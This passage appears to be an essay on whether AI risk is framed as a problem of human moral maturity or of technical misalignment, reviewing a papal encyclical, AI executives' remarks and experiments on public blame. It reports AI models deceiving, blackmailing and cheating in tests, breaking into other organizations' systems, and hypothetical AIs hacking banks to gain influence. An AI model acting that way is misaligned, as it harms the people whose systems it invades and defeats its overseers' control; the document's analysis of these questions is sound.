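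In paragraph 99, Leo writes that AI systems imitate some functions of human intelligence, often faster than people can, but have no experiences, body or conscience. They do not judge good and evil or "bear responsibility for consequences". If he is right, a person has to bear that responsibility, but it does not follow that the danger must also come from a person. Wiener's bottle factory had no conscience either. If anything, there is more reason to worry about what a system will do when it acts on its own without judging good and evil.

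Leo writes that when AI affects someone's rights, opportunities or freedom, its use is "never a purely technical matter". He is thinking of a program that decides who deserves help. Officials can use such a program to avoid responsibility, and it leaves no room for mercy in unusual cases. Mowshowitz objects that written rules leave no room for mercy either, and that strict rules often protect poor people, who lack the connections to get an exception made. This is a good objection to some of Leo's examples, but someone still has to choose the rules and answer for them.

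Paragraphs 104 to 107 turn from ethics to politics. Leo denies that AI is neutral, since in his view it acquires "the characteristics of those who devise, finance, regulate and use it", a line Levin quotes in *Pope Leo’s First AI Encyclical*. Leo concludes that appeals to ethics are not enough without law and clear lines of responsibility. Harcourt, in *Three cheers for Magnifica Humanitas*, agrees and thinks deciding who is liable may be the biggest problem in governing AI.

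In paragraph 107 Leo discusses alignment by name, describing it as "the moralization of machines", and argues that giving AI better morals is not enough if only a few people choose them. He wants open discussion of the values that companies put into their systems, and political involvement "capable of slowing things down when everything is accelerating". This is the question "aligned to whom?" in religious language. Like most people who ask it, Leo assumes that the few who control AI can give it the morality they choose. Yudkowsky and Soares deny this, and Leo's own paragraph 98 gives some reason to doubt it.

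### The earlier note and the missing risk

The Church had said more about machines that escape control sixteen months before the encyclical, in *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), which two Vatican departments drafted and Pope Francis approved. The document mentions artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system that could do any intellectual task a person can. In paragraph 45, *Antiqua et Nova* states, much as Arthur Samuel did, that AI systems "ultimately pursue goals that humans have assigned to them". It then warns, much as Norbert Wiener did, that as models learn more independently, people's ability to control them "may effectively diminish".

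In paragraph 101, part of a discussion of autonomous weapons, the drafters report that some researchers fear for the survival of "entire regions or even of humanity itself". The drafters say this danger demands serious attention, but in the next paragraph they call it theoretical and describe misuse by malicious people as the "more immediate and pressing concern". They argue that AI, like any tool, extends human power, and that history shows what people have done with power.

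Near its end, the note repeats Pope John Paul II's question of whether progress is making man "more mature spiritually" and "more responsible". It also quotes the Russian philosopher Nicholas Berdyaev, who thought it "unworthy to transfer responsibility from man to a machine". Berdyaev was objecting to people who blame machines for social problems, and the Dutch tax authority that blamed its scoring system would have deserved the same criticism. But he was writing about who must answer for a harm, and an engineer who asks why a machine went wrong is not excusing anyone.

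Critics quickly noticed that Leo left AGI and existential risk out of his encyclical. Mowshowitz agrees with him that people can steer AI and should not leave it to the market, but thinks Leo deals only with "relatively mundane" dangers because he denies that AI can think. Shakeel Hashim, in Transformer's *What the Pope got wrong* (2026), compares the parts of the encyclical on biased algorithms, water use and control of data to an AI ethics paper from 2022. He accepts that these are real problems but finds it strange that they dominate a landmark document of 2026.

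Häggström is more enthusiastic in *Pope Leo XIV is concerned about AI*. He praises paragraphs 98 and 107 and hopes that the Church will join an alliance against reckless AI companies. But he finds it "bizarre" that such a wide-ranging text doesn't mention misaligned superintelligence, and he traces the omission to paragraph 99. Häggström suggests that if Leo believes AI merely imitates intelligence, he may assume that it can never seriously challenge human beings.

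This is plausible, but *Antiqua et Nova* denies at even greater length that AI has intelligence in the human sense, and it still discusses existential risk. The belief in paragraph 99 therefore can't be a sufficient reason for leaving existential risk out. Leo or his advisers may have wanted to avoid speculation, or thought the earlier note had covered the subject.

Leo's defenders say he was writing about the AI people have now. Levin, a sympathetic reader, also finds the omission notable, but treats the encyclical as the start of a conversation and hopes for another one before AGI arrives. The Contrarian's *The Pope Is Not Impressed by Your Bots* praises Leo for avoiding "apocalyptic doomerism". According to First Things' *In Magnifica Humanitas, Leo Defends the Human Person*, his deeper subject is what a human being is, not AI. A commenter on Hashim's article pointed out that nobody knows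 whether AI will keep improving so quickly, and that warnings many people find exaggerated can backfire.

This is partly right, since a pope writes to be read for decades and has little to gain from relying on a forecast. But models had already shown misalignment by May 2026. Amodei's essay had listed deception, blackmail and cheating among the things they had done in tests. Two months after the presentation, Anthropic reported the first of the incidents in which its models had broken into other organizations' systems. Leo could have discussed such behavior without mentioning superintelligence.

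Leo's remedies give his defenders a better argument. Levin points out that Leo wants the world to "disarm" AI, meaning it should give up the race for dominance as well as the weapons. A political power to slow development would also be useful if the machines themselves turned out to be the problem. But somebody has to decide when to use that power, and officials who expect only human misuse may not check whether a model is hiding its shortcuts. *AI Is Not Another Tower of Babel* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, instead criticizes the encyclical for dwelling on dangers and saying too little about how AI could improve people's lives.

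### An engineer at the Vatican

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads research on what happens inside AI models, spoke at the presentation. He and Amodei had worked together on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* ten years earlier. In *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"*, Olah (2026) began by saying that every leading AI company, including his own, works under incentives that "can sometimes conflict with doing the right thing". He named commercial survival, the wish to stay at the frontier, geopolitics, pride and ambition. Because these incentives affect even sincere people, he wanted critics who are not subject to them.

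That argument concerns structure more than character, and it resembles the race model, in which well-meaning teams cut their precautions. Olah also said that people are mistaken if they think AI is best left to computer scientists like him. Mathematics and programming make the systems possible, but he thinks what character a model should have is a question for religion, philosophy and society as a whole.

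Olah asked the Church to help share the gains from AI with poor countries, imagine what a good life alongside it would look like, and work out what AI models are. He politely disagreed with Leo on the last question. Leo had written that AI feels neither joy nor pain. Olah said his team finds internal states that "functionally mirror joy, satisfaction, fear, grief, and unease", and that he does not know what that means. Both statements can be true if a state can function like joy in a system without anyone feeling it, but Olah clearly regards the question as open.

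Olah did not warn that a model might escape human control either, though he surely knew more about that problem than most people in the hall.

### What engineering can't settle

The simplest explanation for the talk of maturity is that part of the problem has no technical solution. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 companies that make DNA to order filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. No federal rule required them to check, and aligning an AI model would not have changed that. Olah said there is no mechanism for sharing wealth across borders, and alignment would not provide one either.

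Even so, maturity may not solve a problem that has no technical solution. Amodei argues that people with the skill to make a biological weapon rarely want to, because they tend to have stable lives and a lot to lose, and that AI could give the same ability to people who do want to. If one adult in 100 million would use it (an invented figure), that would be 50 people among five billion adults. Unprecedented moral progress might halve that number, but 25 would still be far too many, since one person could carry out an attack. Sermons and essays are least likely to reach these people, so laws on DNA orders and filters on AI models would do more to stop them.

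If this explanation were complete, speakers would talk about maturity when they discuss misuse or poverty, and about engineering when they discuss misalignment. Amodei mostly follows this pattern, except in his opening and closing pages, but *Antiqua et Nova* raises the loss of control and then returns to human responsibility.

People have also used the same language about other technologies. Bradley used it about the atomic bomb, and John Paul II's 1979 question about spiritual maturity concerned progress in general. The claim may be true of every technology, but people who made it before today's AI systems were built can't have learned it from studying them.

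### Tools and plain words

People who regard AI as a tool can hold only people responsible for the harm it causes. This explains much of *Antiqua et Nova*, in which the Vatican calls AI "a tool, not a person" and says that only a human being is truly a moral agent. This is hard to fault as a claim about who must answer for harm. If a car's brakes fail, we hold the manufacturer responsible, not the brakes. But we also want to know why the brakes failed, and someone who has already decided who is to blame may feel less need to find out.

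The view of AI as a tool is not the main reason these leaders talk about human character, since people who see AI as something stranger do so too. Amodei compares training a model to forming a child's identity, and Olah compares it to bringing a fictional character to life, yet both speak of humanity's conscience or character at least as warmly as religious leaders do. Nor does the tool view always lead to this concern. Samuel thought machines were tools and concluded that there was little to fear.

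People can also use and understand moral language without technical knowledge. A priest can preach about greed without knowing what a reward model is. Explaining why an honest developer might train a dishonest system takes several steps, and a listener can get lost at any of them. A slogan about ethical infants is easier to follow, which may be why people remember that line of Bradley's speech and not his plan for inspections.

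But the technical case can be simple too. Wiener made it with a fairy tale. Leo himself explained in a few sentences that developers grow AI systems and do not fully understand them, and Levin thinks he deserves immense credit for telling a global audience clearly. If lack of knowledge were the main reason for moral language, people would use less of it as they learned more. Yet the technical safety researchers who signed *The MisAnthropic Statement* made a charge that was entirely about conduct. Amodei and Olah wrote about vases and mops in 2016 and about humanity's soul and conscience in 2026, after ten more years of studying the subject. By then they were also prominent and addressing a different audience.

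### Who owns the problem

The sociologist Joseph Gusfield studied how Americans came to see drunk driving as a public problem. In *The Culture of Public Problems* (1981), he observed that groups have unequal power to define a problem. He called this power "ownership". The owners of a problem are the people whom reporters and officials consult about it, and whose account of it others accept. Gusfield also distinguished what causes a problem from who has to do something about it. A fatal crash on the way home from a bar might be due to the drinker, the car, the road or the lack of a late bus, but American officials and researchers had concentrated on the drinker.

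Ownership of a problem can pass from one group to another. Protestant churches owned the problem of alcohol in America through the nineteenth century and into the twentieth, when most people saw drinking as a moral failing. They lost much of that authority after Prohibition ended, as doctors and researchers came to treat alcoholism as a disease. Some groups would rather not own a problem. For decades, car makers were content to have people blame drivers for crashes, because then nobody expected the companies to redesign the steering column.

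On this account, Leo describes AI as a moral problem because people will listen to a pope on moral problems. He has some special authority on human dignity but none on reward hacking. In the encyclical, he seems to claim the issue for the Church. UnHerd's reviewer complains that he takes great pains to show that the Church has a right to speak about AI, and counts 3,500 words summarizing earlier encyclicals. An essay in The Immanent Frame calls the encyclical a moral intervention that recasts the risks of AI in terms of Catholic teaching. The Contrarian recommends it to politicians as an example of how to "own an issue". Olah supported the Church's claim by telling the audience that some of the most important questions belong to religion.

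None of this makes Leo insincere. People notice the causes they have been taught to look for, and an engineer who sees a fault in the AI's training process may be doing the same.

The Vatican again provides evidence against this explanation. The Church had the same kind of authority in January 2025, when it was willing to discuss AGI and the loss of control. Transformer also quotes Paolo Benanti, a Vatican adviser on AI, as saying that nobody should develop superintelligence "without sufficient oversight". The explanation doesn't easily account for Amodei either, since he has ample technical authority and still writes about the soul of the species.

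Gusfield might have replied that Amodei wants a say in more than engineering. Amodei's essay also covers war, taxation and democracy, where he may gain standing from moral seriousness because his background in machine learning gives him no special standing. That seems right, but a theory that can explain any choice of words by the speaker's wish for authority is hard to refute. Researchers could test it better by comparing what the same people say to engineers and to the public in the same year. If Amodei and Olah spoke about character as much to their own engineers as they do in public, a wish for authority would not explain why they speak about it.

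### Whose interests it serves

In 1971, the American group Keep America Beautiful ran a television advertisement with the slogan "People start pollution. People can stop it." Makers of bottles and cans helped fund the group, and many opposed laws requiring a deposit on each container. The slogan was true, and it was convenient for these companies because it directed attention to people who littered.

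The word "humanity" can serve a similar purpose in talk about AI. Amodei writes that "humanity is about to be handed almost unimaginable power", which leaves out who is handing over that power. Anthropic is one of a few companies doing so. If the whole species is being judged, an AI company seems no more responsible than anyone else.

Talk of maturity can also promote the product. UnHerd's reviewer calls dire warnings that work as publicity "criti-hype", a term from the technology scholar Lee Vinsel. A chief executive who warns that a product will test humanity's character is also telling investors that it is very powerful. Ten months after Amodei's essay appeared, Anthropic sold its shares to the public in a record offering. The offering doesn't show why he wrote the essay, and he had held similar views for years. A warning that helps a business can also be correct.

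There is also evidence against this suspicion. Amodei lists AI companies, after governments, among the groups that might misuse AI to gain power, and says they deserve a lot of scrutiny. An executive who only wanted to shift the blame would be unlikely to say this. Wagman (2026) pairs Amodei's statement with Olah's remarks about incentives and asks what Silicon Valley and the Vatican know that governments do not.

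Confessions are easy to make, however, so a more useful test is whether speakers support remedies that would hurt their own interests. Amodei's record on this is mixed. The disclosure laws he supports mostly require what Anthropic was already doing, and the ban he wants on selling chips to China's government would hurt chip makers and Chinese rivals much more than Anthropic. But he also calls for heavier taxes on great wealth, perhaps aimed at AI companies in particular. He says filters against biological weapons account for close to 5% of the cost of running some models, and no law required Anthropic to pay for them.

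Self-interest does not favor one framing over the other either, since a company that describes AI safety as an unsolved scientific problem has a good reason to raise money for its own scientists. Self-interest also hardly explains Leo's framing, because he has no AI to sell. An omission in his encyclical could still be convenient for the companies, even if he did not intend it to be. Another comment on Hashim's article asked whether the head of an AI company would rather receive an encyclical about water and data or one demanding independent tests before every release.

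Ownership seems to explain Leo's language best, while Amodei's is better explained by how many of the risks on his list would remain even if Claude did exactly as it was told. Because people speak of "maturity" for such different reasons, the word is a poor guide to what they think is wrong with AI, and the remedies they propose are a better one. Amodei wants researchers to look inside the models, Leo wants governments to be able to slow the companies down, and *Antiqua et Nova*, again quoting Berdyaev, calls for "an intensification of spirituality".

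## What experiments show about the effect of each framing

When Pope Leo and Dario Amodei speak of humanity's maturity, they may change what listeners want done about AI. It is hard to tell from speeches alone whether they do, because people often listen to speakers they already agree with. An experiment avoids this problem by randomly assigning people to read different versions of a message.

In the most direct test of the two framings, all participants read about the same incident, such as an AI agent breaking into a company's computers. One group also reads that the developer rushed the system out. Another also reads that the developer took every known precaution, and that nobody yet knows how to make such a system obey. A third group reads only about the incident. Participants then say whom they blame and whether they would support fines, research funding, a delay or a ban.

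As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment comparing the effects of the two framings. Cost is unlikely to be the reason. Researchers would need about 1,470 people in each of three groups, or some 4,400 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in support for a delay from 60% to 65%. An experiment on AI headlines in 2024 recruited 4,800 people.

Researchers have varied things close to the two framings, such as a message's topic or wording, or how much choice an AI has in a story, but not the framings themselves. They have also measured different effects, including clicks, blame, fear and support for laws, and a text can have one of these without the others.

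### Emails to legislators

The largest experiment on politicians took place in late 2021. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 U.S. state legislative offices. Some offices received a story about AI, some received expert information, and the rest received only background on the think tank. The emails also stressed either economic and international competition or the social and ethical effects of AI. All invited the legislator to a webinar that December.

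Compared with the background email, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories by 34%. Schiff and Schiff treat the two as equally effective. The ethical emails drew as much engagement as the economic ones, regardless of party. Offices in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions engaged more, as did offices in states that had not yet passed AI laws.

Engagement here means clicking a link, registering for the webinar, or attending it. The percentages are relative, so if a hypothetical 10 offices in 100 had responded to the background email, a 34% increase would bring that to 13 or 14. A legislator may click on a story out of curiosity or to prepare an argument against it, and the experiment did not track votes.

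The experiment also did not test the technical framing, because the ethical emails were about social harms, not the difficulty of controlling AI. One of the stories, which Schiff and Schiff describe in an article for the London School of Economics, was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. A reader could blame the software for the wrong match or the police for trusting it. The result does show that moral language doesn't put legislators off a technical subject, at least when they are deciding whether to read more.

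Public discussion of ethics seems to have had less influence on Congress. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, collected about 4.9 million tweets about AI by members of the public from 2017 to 2019, along with 1,477 by members of Congress. He used text analysis to find those that presented AI as a matter of innovation, ethics or international competition, and tested whether a rise in one group's tweets helped predict a later rise in the other's.

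When the public tweeted more about AI in general, or about its economic side, Congress tended to tweet more about AI afterward. Public tweets about ethics had no such effect. Ethics came up in 28% of Congress's AI tweets but only 5% of the public's, so members of Congress may have been hearing about it from somewhere else.

Schiff warns that his method gives only limited evidence about causes, because the public and Congress may both react to the same news, with Congress reacting a little later. He also counted safety as part of ethics, along with bias, human rights and other concerns, and he notes that a separate "AI safety" frame became popular only after the period he studied. So his results can't show whether Congress responds differently to people who worry about controlling AI and people who worry about how companies behave.

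### Blame in a story about a bank

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, came closer to testing the two framings. They ran five experiments with people in Britain and the United States, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays research participants. Everyone read a short story in which a person and an AI system each play a part in hacking bank accounts, and people lose money as a result. Participants then rated how much each party had caused the loss and how much blame it deserved, on separate scales from 0 to 100.

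The experiment that varied how much the AI decided for itself had about 160 participants. In a story of plain misuse, the user told the AI to make money by hacking accounts. Average blame was 86.7 for the user and 47.4 for the AI. In another version, the user asked only for money, and the AI chose to hack. Average blame fell to 49.7 for the user and rose to 73.7 for the AI.

In the last version, the AI chose the goal as well. After talking with the user, it inferred that money would increase its influence in society, and hacked the banks to get some. This is much closer to what alignment researchers fear most, but the ratings hardly changed, at 49.4 for the user and 73.2 for the AI. Participants seem to have cared much more about whether the AI chose the crime than about whether it also wanted power.

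These results show that changing who decided what in a story can shift blame by more than 25 points. Framing matters in this limited sense, because a reporter who writes that a user "had an AI hack a bank" and one who writes that an AI "decided to hack a bank" will lead readers to blame different parties. But Carro and Lagnado changed the facts of the story, and their participants were right to blame a user who ordered a burglary more than one who didn't. Framing in Entman's sense instead stresses different parts of the same facts.

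In another experiment, with 160 new participants, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that an AI gave instructions to a person. Combined with the earlier results, this gives the average blame for a human and an AI in the same position:

| Role in the story | Blame if a human has the role | Blame if an AI has the role |
|---|---|---|
| Orders the other to hack the accounts | 87 | 57 |
| Hacks the accounts on orders | 87 | 47 |
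| Asks the other only to make money | 50 | 26 |
| Is asked only for money and chooses to hack | 94 | 74 |

In every role, people blamed the human more than the AI, by 20 to 40 points. The difference was largest for following orders, apparently because participants thought that a person could have refused and that an AI had much less choice. Most people therefore seem to believe that humans are responsible even before they hear from religious leaders or executives.

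### Adding the developer

Real incidents usually involve a developer too, so Carro and Lagnado included one in the story. In the version where the user orders the hacking, the developer had discovered in testing that the AI could attack banks, but released it anyway to beat competitors. In the version where the AI chooses the hacking, the developer had not run the security tests at all. About 80 people read each version.

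Participants thought the developer had done a lot to cause the loss, even though it had acted long before the crime. They judged the developer about equally harshly whether it had ignored the tests or skipped them. When the AI chose the crime, they considered the developer about as much a cause as the AI. Mentioning a developer reduced the blame on the user but barely changed ratings of the AI.

These participants could blame a machine for its choice and still hold the company to account, so they did not see a responsibility gap, in which no person seems answerable. Matthias asked whether blaming the maker would be fair, and people often blame others unfairly, so this finding does not refute him. But it suggests that a company can't expect to escape public anger by stressing how independently its system acted.

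A British poll by YouGov had similar results. YouGov asked who was primarily responsible when an AI system went rogue and breached another company's systems. In every age group, between 55% and 58% named the AI company. Only 8% of all respondents named government or regulators, and 64% thought companies should be legally liable for damage their AI systems cause.

But Carro and Lagnado's developer was careless in both versions. The technical framing is about a developer who runs every known test and still releases a system that robs a bank, and nobody in these experiments read about such a company. If people blamed it as much as the careless one, they would be holding developers responsible for the outcome regardless of their conduct, much as the law in many states does with dog owners. If they blamed it much less, companies would have a strong motive to say that current science could not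 have prevented their failures.

In the last of the five experiments, the story described the AI as two components, a language model that made the plan and a tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, average blame for the user was 28, compared with 50 in the earlier story with a single system, even though the user had done the same thing in both. Technical detail may reduce the blame people receive just by giving readers more things to blame. The comparison is a little weak because Carro and Lagnado recruited the two groups for separate experiments.

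### When nobody knows who made the mistake

In the bank story, readers know who decided what. After a real accident this is often unclear, and people then seem to blame the human more readily. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with about 1,800 people. Participants read about a bank employee who approved loans together with either another person or an AI. The team made an error, such as discriminating against applicants or lending people more than they could repay. An audit blamed the team, but the story didn't show which member had made the mistake.

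Participants divided responsibility between the employee and the partner by moving a slider. They assigned the employee 7 to 14 more points out of 100 when the partner was an AI. They did so even when they imagined themselves as the employee, and so had a reason to blame the machine. In one study, they gave themselves 48 points when working with an AI and 41 when working with a colleague. The size of the harm made no clear difference.

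Nyilasy and colleagues think people see an AI as having less autonomy, or less freedom to do otherwise. In the study that measured this, perceived autonomy accounted for a little under half of the effect. They did not register their predictions before collecting the data. Participants also had to use a slider that traded one party's responsibility against the other's, and they could not assign any to the bank that set up the team or the company that sold it the AI.

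These findings are more consistent with the bank experiments than they seem. People blamed the AI more when they were told explicitly that it had chosen to commit a crime, and blamed the human more when the story left this unclear. They appear to assume that someone controls a machine unless they are told otherwise. A vague report of an AI accident may therefore lead readers to blame the employee closest to it, even if that employee could not have prevented it.

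### Does it matter how writers describe AI?

Many critics worry that language that makes AI sound human may lead readers to blame the machine and forget the company. For example, the model is the subject of the Straits Times' headline about the false tip in Philadelphia.

The evidence on such wording conflicts. *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* reports that presenting an AI as an agent instead of a tool affects how people assign responsibility. The researchers expected a weaker effect among people who know AI well, because they already have their own idea of how it works. Earlier work on robots gave some support for this. Factory workers saw a robot as more human when its description said that "Paul waits patiently" during their lunch break, but a later study of technology students found no such effect.

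*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) found little or no immediate effect. American participants read seven or eight pages of articles about either chatbots or the systems that recommend films and products. One version said nobody fully understands how AI models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other said nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants ranked the user, the developer and the AI by responsibility for various harms. They also answered questions about jobs, safety testing, loss of human control and the overall effect of AI on society.

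Hou and colleagues compared the human-like and neutral versions of the articles on 13 measures, using the 815 responses left after excluding people who failed a reading test. The data favored no difference on 12 measures and were inconclusive on the other. But people read the articles only once, and a small effect could build up over years of headlines.

A separate group of 97 people read articles warning of catastrophe from AI, and their opinions did change. They became more pessimistic about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing. Hou and colleagues measure the strength of this evidence with a Bayes factor, which shows how much better the data fit a change than no change. It was about 147,000 for opinions of AI's effect on society and 37 for confidence in safety testing. Researchers usually consider anything above 10 strong evidence.

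The warnings did not change whom people held responsible. The data favored no shift over a shift by a factor of about 5 for users and 3 for developers. The results on loss of control were inconclusive. So people can become much more worried about AI in half an hour without changing whom they hold responsible for it.

This part of the study is less reliable than the comparison of wordings, because Hou and colleagues compared the 97 readers only with their own earlier answers. The questions about responsibility and safety testing also differed before and after the reading, and everyone got them in the same order. If the later questions on testing were more likely to elicit doubt, that would explain some of the drop in confidence. The question about society was the same both times, so that result is more reliable.

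### Fear and support for laws

Many campaigners expect people who see AI as more dangerous to support stricter laws. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) tested part of this expectation in four experiments with 2,702 Americans. Participants read about a fictional office assistant called Corion. In one version, people had to switch Corion on and tell it what to do. In another, it switched itself on when a cool breeze blew through the room, gave up its calculations and began reading about wind.

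In all three experiments that varied Corion's autonomy, the self-directed version made people rate AI in general as somewhat more harmful but did not raise their support for banning advanced AI. Describing Corion as sentient (able to feel) raised support for bans in one experiment, lowered it in another and did not change it in the largest.

When Pauketat and colleagues led people to see AI as more harmful, support for bans did not change. Yet people who thought AI more harmful did tend to support bans more, with correlations of about 0.5. A general outlook, such as distrust of technology, may produce both opinions. An ordinary poll would have found only the correlation, and readers might have concluded from it that raising fear would raise support.

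The result is less discouraging for campaigners than it looks. The increase in perceived harm was small, and the worst Corion did was neglect its work. The questions about bans also didn't match the story well, since one was about AI-enhanced humans and another about sentient AI. Someone alarmed by an office assistant that acts on its own initiative might well want rules for office assistants without supporting those bans.

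*Attributional ambiguity in AI-mediated harm* (2026), an online survey of 705 people, links the belief that a company was at fault for harm done with AI to anger and empathy, and these emotions to a demand for regulation. But the researchers did not assign anyone to blame the company, and people who already wanted regulation may have been quicker to see a company's fault. The survey therefore does not establish that blaming companies produces support for regulation, which would be good evidence that the responsibility framing works.

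Other experiments show that a text can affect support for policy. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave a representative sample of 2,142 Americans either good or bad news about AI and the environment. The good news reduced support for regulation and increased support for subsidies. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, another representative survey, people who read a text describing AI as "social progress" supported AI more than those who read one describing it as a "Pandora's box". Pictures of friendly or menacing machines made no difference on their own.

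Both experiments compared praise of AI with criticism. The responsibility and technical framings are both critical but give different causes for the danger, so their effects on overall support for regulation are likely to differ less than those of praise and criticism.

Support may also have little room to grow. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, surveyed 1,007 likely American voters. Its report, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), says that a majority preferred binding oversight under every framing in the survey, and 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. The group wrote the questions and made people choose between two options, which tends to produce large majorities. But in the British poll by YouGov, about two-thirds of people also supported stricter government regulation of AI testing.

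If most people already want rules, it is more useful to ask which rules a framing leads them to choose. For example, someone who thinks the danger lies in negligent companies can demand an off switch, as California's SB 1047 would have required. Someone who accepts Wiener's argument would ask whether anyone can guarantee that people will know in time when to use it. The two framings would be most likely to divide people over whether to punish developers or wait for the science, but respondents are seldom asked in polls to choose between these.

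### Warnings about extinction

When AI researchers and executives signed a statement in 2023 on the risk of extinction from AI, critics objected that such warnings distract the public from harms that AI already does. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. Each group read five headlines with short introductions about either the catastrophic risks, the present harms or the benefits of AI, while a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times to keep the tone the same across groups.

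The headlines about catastrophe made people think AI was more capable of causing one, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. In every group, people thought these present harms were more likely than a catastrophe.

One of the experiments, with 3,000 participants, gave the critics some support. Catastrophic headlines lowered participants' ratings of the impact of present harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, though the drop was just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. The next experiment was larger and found no such drop. It therefore seems unlikely that catastrophic headlines strongly distract individual readers from present harms.

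But the critics were also worried about newspaper coverage, research budgets and parliamentary time, which are more limited than people's ability to worry about several dangers at once. The headlines also differed in much more than the cause of the danger. They contrasted enormous future harms with smaller present ones, and each kind can involve either bad conduct or faulty systems. Hoes and Gilardi therefore tested a different dispute from the one between moral and technical framings, though the two often occur together.

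People may believe a warning and still not act on it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk came last.

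Trippenbach and colleagues are campaigners who want to build public demand for AI regulation. They work for the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. They take the risk of extinction seriously and would presumably have liked that message to work, so their aims give no obvious reason to doubt the result. To explain the result, they suggest that people avoid reminders of death and find it hard to imagine a danger with no precedent in their own lives.

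But their method only ranks messages against each other, so even the message that came last could be persuasive. Without a group that saw no message, the method can't show whether any of the 18 is. Participants also didn't sign or write anything, and what people say they would do may differ from what they do, as with the software developers who imagined applying a code of ethics. The campaigners' own focus groups give a reason to doubt the winning theme. People cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected them with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

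Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about existential risk. Scenarios with such weapons usually involve a human who misuses AI, so people may find a human villain more convincing than a machine nobody can control. The result could equally mean that people have heard of nuclear weapons but not of misalignment.

Campaigners can also combine the two framings. In July and August 2026 the consultancy Engagious showed messages to groups of conservative and liberal Americans, who turned a dial to show their reactions. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that one sequence worked with both conservative and liberal men and women. It started with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, moved on to the OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face, and ended with catastrophes caused by humans. The listeners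 evidently accepted both framings in one message, but a few focus groups are weak evidence, and testing the parts together can't show which of them people responded to.

### Telling people that humans are in charge

The research behind FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) comes closest to testing the responsibility framing by itself. The guide, written for advocates who want the public to understand bias in AI, draws on survey experiments, focus groups, and interviews held before and after people read a message. FrameWorks found that many Americans think of AI as an objective tool. When something goes wrong, they blame the person using it rather than the technology, the company or the market, so they tend to underestimate the need for government regulation.

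This seems to contradict the British poll, in which most people blamed the AI company. The results probably differ because YouGov asked about a system that had gone rogue, while FrameWorks studied how people think about harm from AI in general. In an ordinary case of fraud or cheating, the user is the obvious person to blame. The message "humans are responsible" can reduce demand for laws on developers if the audience takes "humans" to mean users.

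FrameWorks therefore recommends telling people exactly which humans are involved and what they do, from choosing the training data to interpreting the results. In its survey experiments, this explanation made people less likely to think that AI can function without humans. FrameWorks also recommends saying that AI finds patterns in data and isn't conscious. In focus groups and interviews, some participants argued that AI thinks for itself and might one day take over. After reading that it isn't conscious, they seemed reassured and began to talk about AI as something people can control.

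FrameWorks considers this a success, because it regards the fear of a takeover as a misconception that keeps people from thinking about bias. The focus groups and interviews had no comparison group, so the evidence is only suggestive. But the result should worry anyone who thinks the technical problem is real, because a machine can pursue the wrong goal without being conscious. Like Samuel, these participants apparently found it reassuring to think of AI as a tool. An advocate who stresses human involvement to win support for regulation may also persuade people that the machines are already under control.
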